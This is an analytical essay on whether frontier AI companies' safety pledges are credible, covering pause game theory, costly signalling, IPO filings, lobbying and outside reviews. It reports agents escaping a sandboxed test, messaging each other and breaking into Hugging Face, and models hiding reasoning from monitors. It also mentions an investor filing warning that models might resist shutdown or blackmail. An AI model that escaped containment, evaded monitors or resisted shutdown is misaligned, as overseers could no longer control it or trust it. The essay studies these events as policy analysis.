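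Dropping the promise also loses the signal that a pause would send, since governments would notice if a leading company stopped work and gave up revenue. If the company instead reported that the risk was unacceptably high and released the model anyway, the report would probably have much less effect. Version 3.0 does at least make it harder to release the model quietly. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors would impose the risk anyway, it has to compare its protections with theirs and describe what it did to encourage regulation. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report, whereas normally the chief executive and one other officer decide.

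Williams and Freund also argued in March that a company should campaign harder for regulation if it believes only regulation can solve the problem. Anthropic has since done so. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for laws requiring frontier developers to publish regular risk reports and hire at least one independent evaluator, and Amodei asked for more in November.

### When does a lone pause reduce the risk?

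Suppose that Marta Lind, the fictional chief executive, has one competitor. If both companies race, the chance of a catastrophe is 10%. If both pause, it falls to 2%. If only one pauses, it rises to 11%, because the more careless company takes the lead. Lind does not know whether her competitor would copy a pause, so call the probability $q$. If she pauses, the risk in percentage points is

$$2q + 11(1-q) = 11 - 9q.$$

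This is below 10 when $q$ is greater than $1/9$, or about 11%. Lind should therefore pause even if she thinks her competitor is quite unlikely to follow, because a joint pause would cut the risk by eight points and a failed one would raise it by only one.

These numbers are invented, and the answer changes a good deal with them. If $R$ is the risk when both race, $P$ the risk when both pause and $L$ the risk after a lone pause, then pausing helps when

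$$q > \frac{L-R}{L-P},$$

provided that $L$ is greater than $R$.

| Change to the example | Pausing lowers the risk if the chance of copying is above |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| A lone pause raises the risk to 15% | 38% |
| A joint pause lowers the risk only to 8% | 33% |
| Four competitors must all copy the pause, each deciding independently | 58% for each |
| Lind resumes work after a month if nobody follows, so a failed pause raises the risk only to 10.1% | 1.2% |
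| A lone pause lowers the risk to 9% | Pausing helps even if nobody copies it |

Anthropic's argument depends on an assumption, questioned in the last row, that the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead. But its chief executive accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If a leading company's main effect is to make everyone else hurry, a pause could lower the risk even if no other company paused. Outsiders cannot measure this effect, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing it is small.

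The chance that a competitor copies Lind's pause depends mainly on what the competitor believes. Once Lind has paused, her competitor faces an 11% risk if it races and a 2% risk if it pauses too. Anyone who accepted those figures and cared mostly about avoiding catastrophe would pause. A competitor that keeps racing must doubt the danger or care more about winning, and Karnofsky thinks some companies near the front do.

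In September 2026, Altman matched Anthropic's offer to independent evaluators on the day it was made. This is a little evidence that companies copy each other, at least when the step requires little sacrifice. A long pause would require far more, and thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has fully kept even its promise to evaluators.

The one-month pause looks good in the table partly because the table leaves out the harm a false alarm could do. If Lind stops, nobody follows and nothing bad happens, people may ignore her the next time. This is the strongest part of Karnofsky's argument, and it supports waiting for evidence that others will find convincing. But a company that waits should decide in advance what that evidence would be.

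### Plans for slowing down together

An agreement between companies would remove most of the risk of pausing alone. In July 2026, staff at frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter with 1,224 employee signatures. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted to prepare for a slowdown, not start one immediately. The letter is too short to be a plan, but they asked for the right preparation, because nobody will slow down in return for a promise they cannot check.

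On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for changing his mind about speed. First, he said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, he feared that a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them, but that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

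He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives independent evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this alone.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, and check that they comply.

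For the last step, he ranked possible agreements by difficulty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Joint standards for testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. The hardest would be a substantial limit on AI development as a whole. This order is sensible because governments could learn to verify small agreements before relying on large ones.

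The September essay's plan is strong on the danger and on outside checks. But only the first step depends on Anthropic alone, and that step lets outsiders watch the company but doesn't slow anything down. The essay's opening summary of the plan includes no speed limit, starting date or fallback if the other steps fail.

The November essay is more definite. Amodei proposed laws based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits to prevent full self-improvement, and control over the general pace. Before any such law existed, Anthropic moved the early training of its next model from November to January, a delay of six weeks, and paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research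 on future models. Outsiders can check whether it waits that long, but the wait will do little good unless the people examining the model can extend it.

Altman and Hassabis supported the September call, and Musk wrote that Amodei was "right", according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*. Altman added that pacing did not mean stopping and that progress would still be rapid, but that safety work was worth going slower for. Their agreement matters less than it seems to, because Hassabis had handed the running of Google DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu in August, and Musk did not commit SpaceX to anything by agreeing.

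### Objections to a joint slowdown

In August, David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, had objected to the related idea of a regulator that would test and approve models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He argued that models would wait in line for tests, China would win, and the largest companies would end up controlling their regulator. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes these remarks and sides with him.

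The queue is a real risk, and anyone proposing such a body should specify how quickly it must decide. The argument about China is weaker than it sounds, because Chinese companies learn partly from American models. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slower American progress would leave Chinese companies with less capable models to train on and worse methods to steal. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports and stronger protection against theft during any slowdown. China could still gain ground, but its own progress would slow too.

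Other critics accept the need for restraint but distrust the people proposing it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, objects to letting a few powerful companies from one country write the rules with an exemption from competition law. A limit on the pace of development could indeed protect whoever is ahead when it takes effect. Governments could reduce this problem by setting the limits themselves and applying them only to the most capable models, so that smaller companies could keep catching up until their own models were capable enough to be covered.

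Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, told the Associated Press that the international cooperation required was "highly unrealistic" at present. If she is right, a company's own policy matters much more than its support for a treaty.

### If no agreement comes

| Company | What a leader has said | What company policy requires without an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei: the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely | Delay only if it has a clear lead or all close competitors have contained the risk |
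| OpenAI | Altman: competitive pressure should never justify recklessness | Halt at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards, with room to adjust if a competitor is careless |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis, now its chair, supported the September call | No pledge to pause |
| Meta | Zuckerberg: Meta must be careful about what it releases openly | No "Stop" trigger |
| xAI | Musk: Amodei is "right" | Shut a system down fully if necessary, with no procedure for deciding |

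Amodei's statement is the most dramatic and one of the hardest to use. He wrote it in brackets, in a sentence where he calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". thezvi sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or of how he would discover that it couldn't. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant developer joined, which would show whether Amodei objects to any pause or only to pausing alone.

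OpenAI has the clearest written rule, but its clause about competitors could cancel that rule precisely when no agreement exists. Musk has enough votes to stop xAI's work himself, and because xAI has no procedure for this, the decision depends entirely on his judgement at the time. Google DeepMind and Meta have given outsiders almost no basis for predicting what they would do.

Companies can pause for a few weeks without a treaty. Anthropic recently delayed its training run although it had found no particular danger, and OpenAI paused some of its own training in August and September. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so investors do not always punish caution, though they might react differently to a year-long delay.

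A company that will not promise to pause for as long as it takes could still publish how many weeks it would wait alone, which test results would extend the wait, and who would decide. Karnofsky has written a private document about the circumstances in which he thinks Anthropic should pause on its own, and has said he may turn it into a public document. He is wary of making it binding because he doubts anyone can define those circumstances well in advance. But Anthropic could publish it as guidance. If those circumstances arose and the company carried on, outsiders could then ask it to explain why.

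## How can outsiders tell whether leaders mean what they say?

A leader can publish the same essay about the dangers of AI whether they fear it or have only noticed that audiences respect such fears. Altman and Musk gave up nothing by endorsing Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. Outsiders learn more from costly signals, which are choices that would require a leader who didn't mean what they said to give up something they value.

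How much a choice reveals depends on how often an insincere leader would make it too. Suppose an observer thinks a leader is sincere with probability $p$. If sincere leaders would take a certain step with probability $s$ and insincere ones with probability $i$, then after seeing the step the observer should put the chance of sincerity at

$$\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)i}.$$

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a leader is sincere. If 90% of sincere leaders and 80% of insincere ones would sign an open letter, seeing the leader sign raises that estimate only to 53%. If half of sincere leaders but only 5% of insincere ones would give up a year's revenue, seeing the leader give it up raises the estimate from 50% to 91%. A refusal lowers it only to about 34%, because half of sincere leaders would also refuse.

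### Four kinds of cost

*Decoding Intentions* applies this theory to AI. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner wrote it in 2023 for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, while Toner was on OpenAI's board. The report takes its four kinds of cost from *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020), a study of threats and promises between states. Quek sorted costs by whether the sender incurs them now or later, and by whether their size depends on what happens next. The examples in the table are CSET's.

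| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, and only after breaking its word | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever happens | A large investment in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever happens | Continuing to account for the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | Now, but the sender can recover some of the money by following through | Investment in models that are easier to interpret |

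Quek also ran experiments on how believable each kind of signal was. Signals with sunk, instalment or tied-hands costs were more convincing than free ones only when the cost was high. Reducible costs helped even when they were low. If people judge AI companies in the same way, small grants and easy pledges will convince almost nobody.

Instalments are also less convincing when the sender can stop paying them. For example, Anthropic has offered to let outside evaluators work permanently inside the company. This will cost Anthropic something every month, but the company could end the arrangement. A contract with a large penalty for ending it early would make the offer more believable.

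*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes two problems that powerful AI creates for such signals. The paper is about the United States reassuring other countries, but both problems apply to companies. One is that a penalty that seems large today may seem trivial to whoever controls a far more powerful AI. California's maximum fine of $1 million for each violation of a company's safety framework is already small. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or $1 million about every 16 minutes.

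The other problem is that intentions and leaders change. Anything Hassabis did in 2025 to show that Google DeepMind would be careful is weaker evidence now that Kavukcuoglu runs it. Patell and Guest therefore also consider steps that would make a promise difficult or impossible to break. For example, an AI company could give an outside body the power to block its training runs, which would still bind the company under a new chief executive.

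### OpenAI's decision to wait

In September 2026 Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public that year. He said it would be an "ill-advised moment" given "everything happening with safety", according to *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026). He said the company had a lot to do on safety and alignment, and on how the industry and governments could work together. The delay looks expensive because a listing would have made it easier for investors to sell their shares. They had put more than $180 billion into OpenAI, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026).

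But OpenAI was already heading for a 2027 listing, so in September Altman gave up only the chance of an earlier one. When OpenAI announced in June that it had filed confidentially, it said a listing "may be a while" because some things were easier to do as a private company. The New York Times reported the same month that OpenAI was considering a delay until 2027, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Rules Out OpenAI IPO in 2026*. In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI would be public in 2027, or possibly sooner if business went well. She added that the $122 billion it had raised in March gave it flexibility, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027*.

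OpenAI also had legal reasons to wait. More than 15 states had opened investigations into the attack on Hugging Face, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026), and a prospectus would have had to address them. Garfinkle takes the safety fears seriously but wonders whether it is easier to talk about an apocalyptic future than about present concerns.

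A chief executive who didn't care about safety would probably have delayed OpenAI's public listing too, so the delay is very little evidence of Altman's sincerity. It isn't evidence against him either, since he may still have been partly undecided and chosen to wait because of safety. OpenAI could make the delay more informative by announcing which safety work it has to finish before going public.

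Anthropic heard the same warnings and went public in November. Both going public and staying private can be defended on safety grounds. A private company can pause without worrying about its share price, but it can also choose not to publish its accounts or its list of risks.

### What Anthropic told investors

Before a company sells shares to the American public, it has to file a registration statement, usually a Form S-1. Anthropic's has 335 pages, 93 of which describe risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX's has more than 250 pages, 38 of which describe risks, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

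Anthropic warns in the filing of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It tells investors that models might resist being shut down or use blackmail to keep running. It also says models that help build their successors could pass on flaws that are hard to detect or fix, and that models might develop too fast for the company to evaluate and safeguard properly.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes false statements in an S-1 expensive. Investors who lose money can sue if a material statement was untrue or misleading, or if the company left out something important, and they don't have to prove that it meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can be liable too, unless they can show they investigated carefully. No comparable law applies to an essay on a chief executive's website.

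However, Section 11 gives companies a reason to overstate their risks. Their lawyers will tend to include even remote dangers, because omitting one may lead to a lawsuit and including it does the company little harm. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that sprawling lists of risks are common. The filing shows that Anthropic thought catastrophe was worth disclosing, but the number of pages about risk is a poor measure of how worried its leaders are.

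The contracts in the filing are more revealing. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, and up to $120.5 billion on computing power from Musk's company by some time in 2029, Hindustan Times reported. Anthropic expects the second agreement to cost about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, while its revenue averaged $2.7 billion a month in the first half of the year.

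These payments are also instalment costs, but they signal that Anthropic intends to keep growing. Though Amodei has promised shareholders that he will take as long as necessary over safety, his company has signed contracts that make waiting expensive. The contracts don't rule out a pause, since Anthropic could use the computing power to serve customers or do safety research during one. But they give a strong argument to anyone in the company who wants to end a pause early.

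The S-1 may still make it a little easier for Anthropic to be cautious, because shareholders who later complain about a costly delay will find it harder to claim they weren't warned. The founders tell investors that Anthropic is "a deeply values-driven organization", and the company describes its approach as different from a typical company's.

### Safety work and models held back

Companies publish few figures on what they spend on safety, and OpenAI has given no running total for its 20% pledge. Anthropic had about 60 research teams working on threats, safeguards and economic effects, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. Outsiders cannot tell how high a priority this work was without knowing how many people were on those teams and in the rest of the company. Anthropic has also committed $200 million, not for alignment but to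 work with governments on AI's effects on the economy and society. That is a little over two days of its revenue in the first half of 2026.

Safety work can also be good business. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that Amodei told Fortune that companies want to buy models that are easy to control and understand. If so, a chief executive who cared only about profit would fund some of the same research, so outsiders can learn little about motives from the spending. The research is still good for the public, because work that customers pay for is likely to survive a change of leadership. Outsiders can better judge sincerity by work that no customer has asked for, such as checking that a model inside the company isn't corrupting its successor.

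A company gives up more when it holds back a finished model. In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, but did not release the model to the public because it was so good at cyberattacks. Anthropic gave selected technology companies access so that defenders could prepare before others had similar models, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*.

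Anthropic gave up public sales of its best model, but the decision also benefited the company. The announcement advertised the model's power, and Anthropic avoided blame for attacks that a public release might have made possible, so fear of lawsuits could have led to the same decision. Still, a company that was indifferent to the danger and eager for revenue would probably have released the model. The decision is better evidence of caution than OpenAI's delayed share offering.

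### What the companies lobby for

Lobbying is a useful check on public statements because companies pay for it and aim it mainly at legislators. Alex Bores, a New York Assembly member, accuses technology companies of a long history of saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. According to Axios, he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. That same week, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that safety limits should become widely mandatory, perhaps enforced by a network of outside auditors.

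OpenAI's record on California's SB 53 is also mixed. The law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI instead asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had joined comparable federal or European arrangements. Meta started a political committee in California to support candidates friendly to the AI industry.

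When New York passed the RAISE Act, both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed it and called for national legislation. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigned against Bores, the act's sponsor. Brockman gave the money personally, so the donation is fair evidence about him but doesn't prove what OpenAI wanted. A year later, he and Altman signed the essay about keeping people in control. Bores is not a neutral critic of OpenAI.

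OpenAI and Leading the Future both argue that a patchwork of state laws would burden developers and that one national standard would be better. The argument is reasonable, and OpenAI did call for mandatory national rules in September. But a company can safely praise a national law that Congress may never pass while opposing a state law that is about to pass. OpenAI could show that it really objects to the patchwork by supporting state audits that would lapse once Congress acted.

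Anthropic's political spending fits its public position better. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI regulation. The donation could also have a commercial motive, since rules that Anthropic already follows would cost more for competitors that don't.

A company can also be open about its failures without waiting for a law. OpenAI told Axios that it was working on a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, admitted that it didn't yet have one. Researchers investigated what was probably another group of OpenAI's agents, which had begun escaping onto the open internet in May. According to WYSO, they wrote that OpenAI appeared to know about this activity but never disclosed it. Publishing such reports would be embarrassing but fairly easy, so failing to publish them weakens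 OpenAI's claim that it wants more outside scrutiny.

### Testimony from inside

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years building models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He also said many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. If that is true, some leaders understate their fears in public, although they are more often suspected of exaggerating them.

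Coxon's statement cost him money. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested (become his to keep), according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Other researchers had resigned over safety after years of work, so they presumably kept their shares. Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, but he attacked both companies, so he probably wasn't trying to help OpenAI.

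His sacrifice is good evidence that he believes what he says, though he could still be wrong. His colleagues spoke to him in private, so he is a useful witness to their fears. He is a weaker witness to misconduct, because he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He worried that a company under pressure to race will eventually cut corners. He also thought that possibly excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China helped people justify pushing ahead.

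Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon and stayed in his job. According to Axios, he wrote that the company was making an honest effort but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to solve the problem. This is the most important testimony about planning, because he would know if a plan existed. He was also admitting a failure in his own field less than three months before Anthropic sold shares to the public.

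Hubinger meant only that Anthropic doesn't know how to align superintelligence, a research problem that nobody has solved. Anthropic could still have a good plan for what to do in the meantime. But any claim by Anthropic to be ready for superintelligence would contradict its own head of alignment science.

Pachocki's essay *An Alien Mind* is harder to interpret, because it appeared the same day OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern. Warning that a product is dangerously powerful can help sell it, and critics have long accused Amodei of exaggerating risks for that reason. Amodei responded in a CBS News interview that people can already verify some of his concerns and will be able to judge the rest later.

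But Pachocki also made an admission that wouldn't help OpenAI sell its products and that a competitor or regulator could use against it. OpenAI mainly checks whether its models are aligned by reading their written reasoning, and he wrote that its ability to rely on this was "progressively diminishing". He explained that models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing any reasoning down.

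Pachocki was equally open about a conflict between OpenAI's beliefs and its conduct. He doubts that the field as a whole should greatly accelerate AI research, especially in the short term. Yet OpenAI directs its research towards self-improving AI because its leaders think this is the only way to stay at the frontier. His best argument for building smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI, although he warns against using this to excuse recklessness. He also promised that OpenAI would unilaterally hold back further scaling "as needed", but did not describe what would make it necessary.

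His sincerity therefore seems fairly well established. That makes OpenAI's position more troubling, because its chief scientist believes the industry is heading somewhere dangerous and the company is still working toward the same goal.

### Private messages in Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins made public some of the founders' private messages to each other. These are better evidence of belief than speeches, because the writers weren't trying to impress the public. In May 2015, Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so someone other than Google should do it first. AI leaders still give much the same justification in public, and Altman, at least, was already giving it in private before OpenAI existed.

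The founders' messages about power are less flattering. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, writing also for Brockman, told Musk that the proposed company structure could leave him in sole control of AGI. They told Altman that they didn't understand why he wanted the title of chief executive so much, and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation. So years before they had a powerful model, the founders had noticed that one of them might use it to gain too much power, and had begun to doubt each other's motives.

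Court records are biased because each side's lawyers choose what to quote. People also write things during an argument that they would later take back. Even if a message from 2017 shows what a founder feared then, outsiders can't tell from it how the same person would act in 2026, with far more money and power at stake.

### Who stays silent

Most employees never say anything in public, and it is hard to tell whether they are content, bound by confidentiality or unwilling to lose their shares. Until 2024 OpenAI had departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it, under terms that could cost them shares they had already earned. It stopped after journalists exposed the practice. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign, even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

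Suppose that 200 of Marta Lind's 1,000 researchers think she is reckless. If speaking out would cost each of them a fortune in shares and only one in a hundred does it, the public hears from two people. If their shares were safe and one in ten spoke out, the public would hear from 20, even though opinion inside the company was the same.

The current and former employees who speak about a company are a biased sample. Very worried researchers are more likely to resign, and some never join, so those who remain may be calmer than the evidence justifies. They also have a financial reason to believe their employer is the responsible one. Former employees may remember the worst of a company and not know what it has fixed since they left.

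The July letter on pacing AI development avoids part of this problem, because a company can hardly punish more than a thousand signatories spread across the industry. But that lower risk also means that signing shows less conviction. The letter is good evidence that concern is widespread among staff, while Coxon's resignation better shows how strongly one of them felt.

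## What have outside examiners and real incidents shown about readiness?

Almost everything outsiders know about these companies comes from the companies or their staff. Independent examiners can check some of it, and accidents show whether a plan works under pressure. In 2026, both pointed to the same weakness. The companies had usually foreseen the danger in general terms and often had a tool that would have helped, but they noticed trouble late because they hadn't switched the tool on everywhere or checked that it was working.

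METR (short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has done much of the examining so far.

### A survey of 16 people

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 scored so well on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work that those tests no longer showed its limits. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey asking 16 of its staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

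METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists several faults in this survey. The lowest answer it offered was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so 16 people who each put the chance at 40% would have produced the same result as 16 who put it at 0.1%. The survey's title named the danger level that Anthropic hoped to rule out, and the key question was in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might encourage lower answers. It also doubted, based on its own trials with software developers, that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work.

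Five of the 16 at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, though one of them had never directly said it didn't. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Still, a company that follows up only with people who gave worrying answers will tend to get a more reassuring result.

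METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had considered only full automation. Progress could speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results, even if people still chose the direction of research.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field after months of public use. If it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed. Anthropic had reached the right conclusion, but its method might have missed a higher risk. The review also didn't cover the much stronger Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced a month before the review came out on 8 May.

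### Twice as fast

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August. The company said AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence, because its best tests could no longer measure improvement, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) pointed out.

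METR compared the public report with a private version and other internal data. On 5 November it concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

On the same day, after an 11-week investigation, METR published its own estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's main capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was less certain than that interval suggests and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

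METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, though with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the rise, AI alone would have raised it to

$$1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 1.72.$$

That is slightly below the doubling that Anthropic's policy sets as a threshold, but the difference is well within the margin of error. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in its share prospectus that it had met it. The company based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

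METR's figure could be too high, because the index consists of tasks that are easy to check and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. The figure could also soon be out of date, because METR found no major obstacle to faster progress over the next 12 months, though it was not confident about this.

The acceleration METR described was close to the case METR had raised in May. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that people still directed the research and AI mainly assisted them. Anthropic had partly foreseen this, since the policy it adopted in February counted a doubling of the pace as dangerous even without full automation. But its Risk Report that month did not properly address the possibility, and six months later the company was still understating how far the acceleration had gone.

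Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. The models were supposed to work in isolation, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

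| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training began leaving each other messages and reached the internet without permission | One team saw some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled July's outage did not know its significance |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about agents moving around the network | On-call staff let the test continue |
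| 4–5 July | The agents' activity caused an outage | Security staff made repairs, and the tests resumed |
| 8 July | Agents again had a message board and internet access | Did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19–21 July | Agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters | Investigated an alert, connected its agents to the attack and said so publicly |

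People had already described the danger in general terms. Reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, has been a familiar problem for a decade, and OpenAI had worked on it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which OpenAI and three other companies took part, assessed the risk of "rogue deployment", meaning AI agents running inside a company without its permission. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien write in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that media reports suggest somebody had warned OpenAI its training methods could lead to this kind of incident. OpenAI's leaders had not publicly described such a break-in, but they could reasonably have imagined one.

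OpenAI also had triggers, in that its tools raised alarms. But nobody was required to stop a test when an alarm sounded, and the team that saw the first signs did not alert the people who needed to know. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

OpenAI had removed some safeguards to measure the most its models could do. That is sensible for such a test, but it leaves a model with the fewest restraints when it is trying hardest to attack something. OpenAI later found that the models were over 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure in this test when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software.

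The lack of monitoring is harder to defend, because OpenAI could have monitored the tests without interfering with the measurement. It already had software that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI says the current version of the software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is somewhat generous, because OpenAI improved the software after learning what the agents had done.

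OpenAI was slow to notice the attack, and Hugging Face, the victim, detected it first. OpenAI began a proper investigation more than seven weeks after the first internal sighting and eight days after the break-in started. The agents did much of their damage at Hugging Face within 13 hours, running their own code on 41 servers and downloading four private code repositories. OpenAI disclosed its role within a day of understanding what had happened.

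### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires monitoring of reasoning in all training and tests that give tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. New rules also cover who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For an attack that takes 13 hours, a 30-minute limit is much better suited than a process that took days.

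On 18 August OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and moved staff to security and alignment. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI said the work had caused significant cost and delay.

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models a second time, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. That was worrying because it resembled the break-in two months earlier and happened despite the new controls. But this time OpenAI stopped work over a small breach, whereas in June its staff had let a test continue after an alert. OpenAI says a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The safety cases it introduced that autumn are meant to make staff look for such problems before a run starts.

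Outside testers have described the monitoring less favorably. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI was using on 21 July to monitor its internal agents, and METR's *Updates* reports that they found a number of new weaknesses. When they began, the system did not cover reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI had written in August that it was already monitoring many of its largest runs before the break-in, so the two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different systems. OpenAI says it now monitors every such run for its most capable models.

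### Eleven months without noticing

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed 11-month gap in its classifiers, the filters against biological and chemical weapons. After discovering the gap, it changed its earlier rating of the risk from known weapons of this kind, but still rated that risk no higher than "low", according to ai.rud.is.

Amodei had clearly named this danger in 2023, and the trigger worked, leading Anthropic to introduce its protections in May 2025. But the gap lasted for most of the time the filters had existed.

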